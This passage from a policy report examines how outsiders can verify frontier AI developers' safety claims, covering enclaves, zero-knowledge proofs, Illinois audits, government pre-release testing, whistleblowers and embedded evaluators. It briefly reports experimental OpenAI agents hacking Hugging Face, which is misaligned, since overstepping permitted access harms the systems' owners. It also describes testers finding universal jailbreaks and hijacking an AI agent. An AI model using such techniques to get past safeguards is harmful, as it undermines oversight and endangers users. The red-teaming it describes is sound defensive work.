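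Both sides also wanted to hide parts of their code. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that each side could black out sections if software confirmed that the hidden code used only approved functions, none of which could send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition was too difficult, and AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, which would be a serious weakness if a regulator suspected Google of cheating. A developer that rents computers from an unrelated cloud company would have less control over the attestation.

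The trial's secret questions make a good score more believable, but Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to customers. Google could add this check by publishing the hash of the tested weights and answering customers from enclaves that verify it, as in the Cambridge design.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, based on NVIDIA's 2023 measurements rather than their own trial. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle. Model size is also an obstacle, because the largest models need many chips working together and the team has not yet extended the method to such clusters.

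#### Trusting the chip and the service

All of these certificates depend on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys from Intel's enclaves and forge attestations. Google's trial also used Intel's enclave technology. A guarded server is hard for an outside hacker to reach, but a developer that owns the server can open it at any time. The regulator should therefore decide where the server is kept and who has physical access to it for any test that could block a release.

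Some companies are starting to answer customers from enclaves to keep their prompts private. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing such a service. Public logs of the certificates would let an auditor check later which code ran on a given day. But a certificate designed for privacy may cover only the code, because a customer worried about snooping doesn't need to know which weights are answering. If regulators want to use these systems to identify models, they should ask for the certificate to include the hash of the weights while companies are still designing the systems.

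### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that a model whose weights have a particular hash gave particular answers to a set of questions. An official can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights or having to trust the developer's chips.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that produces such proofs for test results. It can combine the proofs for individual answers into one proof that reveals only the final score. The same method works after release: an official picks an answer that a customer received and challenges the developer to prove that it came from the tested weights. The developer can answer customers immediately and produce proofs only when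 challenged. If Tamarack secretly used another model for 1% of its requests, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing the substitution.

The difficulty is that a proof takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to prove every step of an enormous calculation. South and colleagues worked with small models, of which the most advanced was a copy of GPT-2, and needed a separate proof for each token. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) cites 67 minutes for one early system to prove a run of a model that size, and about 16 to 22 seconds for two later systems. For Llama-2-7B, which is more than 50 times larger, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run with zkLLM, one of those later systems, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

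Proving became much faster in 2026. *Sable* (2026) describes proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model that take 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM's, partly because of a faster chip. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, but a system called FlashProve does. *Sable* cites a FlashProve proving time of 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter the model actively uses, on a model much larger than Sable's.

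At that rate, Tamarack could afford to prove its toxin exam. Assume that its model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and spends 2,000 tokens on each of the 150 questions, or 300,000 in total:

0.56 × 10⁻¹² seconds × 10¹¹ parameters × 300,000 tokens = 16,800 seconds

That is less than five hours on one GPU, compared with more than ten days at zkLLM's rate. Proving 100,000 agent runs of 50,000 tokens each would take the same GPU almost nine years. The five-hour and nine-year estimates are probably too low, because FlashProve's figure comes from texts of 1,024 tokens and longer texts require extra work. Tamarack could use many GPUs at once or prove only a random sample of the runs.

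Other researchers save time by checking only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves that randomly chosen layers of a model were computed correctly, and its largest test was a single run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the developer commit to every intermediate number and then reveal those along one random path through the model. An official can check this path in about 12 milliseconds, but also sees the weights along it and could miss cheating elsewhere in the calculation. Repeating the check makes cheating more likely to be caught but reveals more of the model.

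A valid proof would not have corrected Tamarack's misleading score of 40%, because the company could prove that figure without mentioning the refusals or the abandoned run. Officials would still need the transcripts and a log of every test that started.

Designs for using these proofs in regulation come mainly from finance. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through the case of a lender proving to an auditor that its credit scores came from an approved model. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes that American banks prove to their supervisors that a particular model version met fairness requirements on a particular dataset. Existing fairness proofs handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and a credit model can be that small, so banks may be able to use them in routine supervision well before frontier developers can.

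## Can auditors and government testers check the developer's work?

Outsiders can check much of what a developer reports, but no checker today combines full access to the company, independence from it, the skill to test a frontier model and the power to stop a release. In 2028, Illinois will give private auditors a legal right to see developers' files, but developers will hire the auditors, who will mainly check whether developers kept their own promises. Government testers are more independent and test the model itself, but in the US and the UK they need the developer's consent. Employees often know the most, but they risk their jobs by speaking out. A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would also have the state place evaluators inside the company.

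| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor (Illinois, from 2028) | Whatever the audit reasonably requires, under the developer's security rules | The developer chooses and pays the auditor | Varies, and specialists are scarce | Reports violations, which the state can punish |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer agrees to give | No fee from the developer, but future access depends on its cooperation | High, especially in hacking and weapons | None over release |
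| Employee | Whatever her job lets her see | The developer pays her salary | Often the highest | Can alert officials |
| Embedded evaluator (California bill) | Works inside the company | The state assigns the evaluator | Depends on whom the state can recruit | The state could respond with an emergency order |

### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois act requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists, even if it had never tested a model. The act doesn't create a license for auditors or a body to inspect their work.

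Suppose Tamarack hires such a firm. The lead auditor can read unredacted versions of everything Tamarack published under the act, and any other material she reasonably needs. Tamarack promised in its framework to run a toxin exam and 100 hours of adversarial testing, so she asks for the exam log and the testers' timesheets and confirms that both tests took place. She checks that the transparency report summarizes the results. She must also assess Tamarack's internal controls, meaning the people and procedures that keep the company to its own rules. This includes checking whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

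Her report must state whether Tamarack "substantially complied". If it deviated in any material way, she must describe and explain the deviation and recommend improvements. She must also list the audit staff and their conflicts of interest, explain her methods, describe the kinds of information she reviewed, and sign the results. Tamarack then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

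Tamarack passes the audit of its testing promises. The auditor has to judge whether the company kept those promises, but not whether they were good enough, so a company with weak promises can pass while releasing a dangerous model.

The audit can reach further in one respect, because it covers every duty in the same section of the act, including the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Tamarack published the conclusion that its model can't give expert-level help. If the auditor finds the abandoned run, in which the model outscored the human experts, she has to consider whether that conclusion was misleading. The same section allows only necessary redactions, so she can also question what Tamarack redacted. The audit need not cover the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

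An audit report that finds violations has no automatic consequence. The attorney general could seek a fine for them, but Tamarack doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

#### Standards that nobody has settled

Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, that phrase refers to established rules about independence, evidence and record-keeping. Frontier AI has no comparable rules. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet produced universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing these systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight evaluation organizations founded in December 2025, recommends a first standard, AEF-1. It covers topics including conflicts of interest and evaluators' freedom to choose their methods, but developers don't have to accept it.

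Auditors could borrow the rules that accountants use to check whether a company has complied with a law or contract. Those rules require criteria precise enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions. A vague framework would therefore be hard to audit as well as enforce, although an auditor could report that it was too vague.

The act allows Tamarack to make the auditor work at its offices and to forbid her to take notes or copies. If it does, she can't keep the working papers that financial auditors must keep. She and Tamarack could store her papers on a locked computer at its offices, but the company would then hold the only detailed evidence of what she saw.

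California has started with the auditors' qualifications. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom signed legislation in September that regulates AI auditors' independence and integrity and sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", which review AI models for safety risks. SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire one. State senator Jerry McNerney had also proposed a commission of industry experts, academics and officials to write voluntary safety standards, according to his office's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*.

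Auditors also need to know when they may talk to the government. A 2025 draft of a California bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, would have let auditors disclose a client's information in response to a regulator's official inquiry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The Illinois act has no similar clause and lets the developer impose confidentiality. If Tamarack's auditor became worried about something outside the scope of her report, she might have to wait for a subpoena before telling the state.

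### How much an audit can establish

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much the auditor saw and what could still be wrong.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor might conclude | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, several model versions and some internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
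| 2, moderate | Months of work with test logs, staff interviews and versions without safeguards | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas she didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years of continuous access to all systems and decisions | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
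| 4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware, several audit teams and surprise inspections | The company is complying even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor could put her own toxin questions to Tamarack's model with its refusal training removed. She might discover that it outperforms the experts without learning that Tamarack had seen the same thing. At level 2, she would also repeat the original exam and look through a sample of the logs. That gives her a fair chance of finding the abandoned run, because level 2 is partly meant to catch companies that pick their favorite results. If the sample missed the run, her report could be wrong even if her work was careful and honest.

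Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might be in 2027 with enough investment in the technology. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, but even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest "large" developer only about 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would gain business if governments required audits.

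The Illinois act doesn't specify a level. It will give auditors a right to much of the material that level 2 requires, but it doesn't require them to run any tests on the model, so a few weeks of reading documents and interviewing staff could satisfy it.

The paper also warns that an accurate audit of one product can mislead readers about the company. Developers run many models at once, including experimental ones with more permissions than any public product. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so an audit of only the released version of ChatGPT would have missed them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organization, and want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when something important changes. Under a yearly schedule, a model that Tamarack releases a month after its audit could go eleven months without a check.

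Some developers have already let outsiders see confidential material. For example, METR read an unredacted version of a company's safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Only someone with access to the unredacted version could judge this, so readers without access must trust METR if they want to rely on its assessment.

### Who pays the auditor

Illinois prohibits a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

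An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' reports can depend on how the auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than auditors under the old system to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

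The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, and they would be harder to copy for AI. A second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether Tamarack "substantially complied". Repeat checks would work best for concrete findings, such as an exam score or the number of hours testers worked.

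The small number of frontier developers makes it even harder for auditors to be independent. A common rule in other fields treats an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's revenue. A specialist firm that audited five developers for equal fees and had no other clients would get 20% of its revenue from each, and losing one contract could force it to dismiss a fifth of its staff.

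Experts are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other specialists take part if they disclose their shares, because excluding everyone could leave too few people. The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires signatories to use independent external evaluators only if they can find qualified ones.

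Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could pay the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues didn't choose between these options, but they wanted progress on an alternative by the end of 2026, before the market grew around the current arrangement. Illinois didn't adopt one, although its emergency management agency will collect fees from large developers. In October, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

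### What government testers do before release

CAISI is part of NIST, and the AI Security Institute is part of the UK's science department. A developer that cooperates gives them access to a model before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed. The institute's staff run their own tests and send the developer the findings. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model.

In autumn 2024, the two institutes (both then called AI Safety Institutes) jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They examined its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The American team tried publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), and most of them worked on the version it tested. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings about four weeks later,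 in November.

The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges. The best of the earlier models they compared it with solved 35%. They called the results of both exercises preliminary because they had limited time and resources, so o1 might have solved more with more extensive testing.

Closer cooperation can help government testers find security flaws. In 2025, by OpenAI's account, CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users, and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two flaws that looked harmless individually because other defenses limited them. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI agent, they could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

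The UK institute studied the same product's safeguards against biological misuse, and later those of GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute versions with some protections switched off, confidential details of how the safeguards worked, and the reasoning of the AI model that monitored conversations. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. With only a customer's access, its testers would have seen that a request failed but not which safeguard had blocked it, and would have needed much longer to find a way around it.

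Government testers can also compare companies over time, which a developer's own staff can't easily do. In December 2025, the UK institute reported that its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A universal jailbreak works on almost any harmful request. The increase was progress, but the testers still found such a jailbreak in every system they examined.

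#### Staff, money and independence

According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in yearly funding in January 2026, while CAISI, its US counterpart, had substantially fewer resources. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor $10 million in 2024. The United States has the smaller testing body even though most of the leading developers are there.

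These institutes don't take fees from the developers they test, so they avoid private auditors' most obvious conflict of interest. But they still depend on developers' goodwill, since a company could refuse to give CAISI its next model after a harsh public report. Government testers also answer to politicians, who may want to promote a national industry or punish a company they dislike. Publishing the methods and findings would help outsiders notice such pressure. The UK institute publishes more than most, but governments generally reveal little about the tests they run.

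A legal right of access, like the one the European Commission has had since August, would remove the dependence on goodwill.

### A mandatory evaluation that can't stop a release

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress make CAISI's tests compulsory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examines the proposal line by line. Under OpenAI's plan, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess the model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them.

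CAISI could not approve or block a release. If it missed its legal deadline because it lacked people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argued that elected governments should set the rules for frontier AI but didn't want one government office to act as gatekeeper.

Khan objects that the "mandatory" evaluation would in practice be close to advice. A company that disagreed with a warning would have to publish it, which could drive away customers, and might have to pay damages if the warning proved right. She thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because publication doesn't prevent the release and damages don't undo the harm.

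Her criticism of the deadline is harder to answer. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes one team four weeks, and the deadline is 30 days. If four developers submit models in the same week, CAISI can finish two evaluations in time, and the other two models go on sale untested. The rule would be weakest when the most new models were arriving. A developer that expected a bad result could deliberately submit its model in a busy week.

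Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. With an extension, an understaffed agency would delay safe products along with dangerous ones. But if the extension were capped at a few weeks, developers would know the longest possible delay in advance, and CAISI could use the time to test the models that worried it most.

A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, somewhat more than the UK institute received. Khan thinks computing power would take up relatively little of this, since running tests is far cheaper than training a model. The main difficulties would be competing with AI companies' salaries and building computer systems for classified work. CAISI would also need to hire people from the companies it tests, because few others have the expertise. The proposal has no rules on conflicts of interest or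 waiting periods for people who move between CAISI and those companies.

Khan also questions who would write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop methods together with the developers, using measurements that the developers supply. This matters most for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because neither has an accepted test. If companies shape the test, they help decide what counts as dangerous, regardless of the statute's wording. Khan accepts that the agency needs the companies' knowledge, but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them.

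OpenAI's plan also includes yearly private audits, and Khan asks whether they are necessary. Governments usually certify private assessors when officials can't handle all the work themselves. With about five frontier developers, officials could do the assessments, which might be quicker to arrange and would avoid the problem of who pays. Khan acknowledges that the workload could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally.

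OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that before CAISI's tests were ready, Illinois's audits could end years before the federal evaluations started.

Anthropic published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The two companies agree that the government should test their models but disagree about what should happen after a failure. The difference may be smaller in practice, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which used export controls to stop Anthropic's models in June. A company that ignored a warning from CAISI would have to consider whether another part of the department might act on it.

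### Employees who speak up

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a test existed. The Illinois act forbids developers from silencing or retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the state, a federal authority, her manager or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. She is protected even if her report is wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe it.

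A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and California's SB 53 uses the same definition. Tamarack's biosecurity lead would qualify. A software engineer who noticed that someone had deleted the logs of the abandoned run might not qualify. An outside contractor who attacked the safeguards would not, because she isn't an employee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who was eligible. In Illinois, employees outside the definition can still use the state's general whistleblower law.

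Whether the section covers an employee also depends on what they report. David Robinson complained that OpenAI moved too fast and had a broken culture. An employee who told Illinois officials the same thing might struggle to point to a specific danger or a broken rule. The section also doesn't cover telling a journalist.

Large developers in Illinois must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, though in a small team the details of a report may reveal who wrote it. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also tell its directors and officers about the reports at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that nobody told them.

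The Illinois act prohibits retaliation against employees, but its main penalty section does not allow a fine for it, and the act gives employees no new right to sue. A fired employee would probably have to rely on the general whistleblower law. Covered employees in California have stronger protection because they can sue, and a court can order the company to pay their legal fees if they win.

Neither state offers whistleblowers a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. At that rate, the maximum first fine in Illinois would yield at most $300,000, which many senior AI engineers earn in less than a year. A reward that size would do little for someone who expected never to work in the industry again. Brundage and colleagues include bounties for whistleblowers in their highest assurance level, which is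 meant to catch a company that is actively hiding something.

### Evaluators placed inside the company

California's AB 1 would have the state assign outside "embedded evaluators" to work inside large AI developers and oversee them, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. A developer counts as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so the definition would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which SB 53's does not.

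The evaluators' greatest advantage could be seeing the work as it happens. A yearly auditor asks about events from months ago and depends on the records that survive. An evaluator who was at Tamarack during the toxin exam could have asked why staff stopped the second run after 80 questions, and seen the 50 correct answers the same day. She could also monitor models that never reach customers, which no government tester saw before the Hugging Face hack.

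She could also take her concerns to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the bill would let the office issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. Neither CAISI nor an Illinois auditor can directly trigger such orders. A second bill, SB 27, would require independently verified monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between safety, research and customers. These reports could help an evaluator notice a large undisclosed training run.

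Nuclear regulators have used a similar system for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant, with free access to the site. The commission normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant, because people who share a workplace with those they supervise may start to see things as the company does. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners, some of whom worked inside the banks they supervised, had been too deferential to the banks.

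AI companies would be harder to inspect than nuclear power plants in some ways. A resident inspector can walk through a reactor building and compare the equipment with a detailed license. An evaluator inspecting Tamarack would have to know which of thousands of computing jobs mattered, without settled standards for judging them. She would also see secrets worth billions of dollars, and the company might want to hire her. The state would need to pay enough to attract skilled evaluators and to bar them from moving straight to a job at Tamarack.

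California's attorney general is a sponsor of the bill. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses it, lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have praised it, though not on their companies' behalf. Mowshowitz says the bill would add embedded evaluators and real enforcement to SB 53 and lower the computing threshold for frontier models to 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's. Legislators have only just introduced the bill and could change any of these provisions. Congress could also override it. One draft federal bill would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years.
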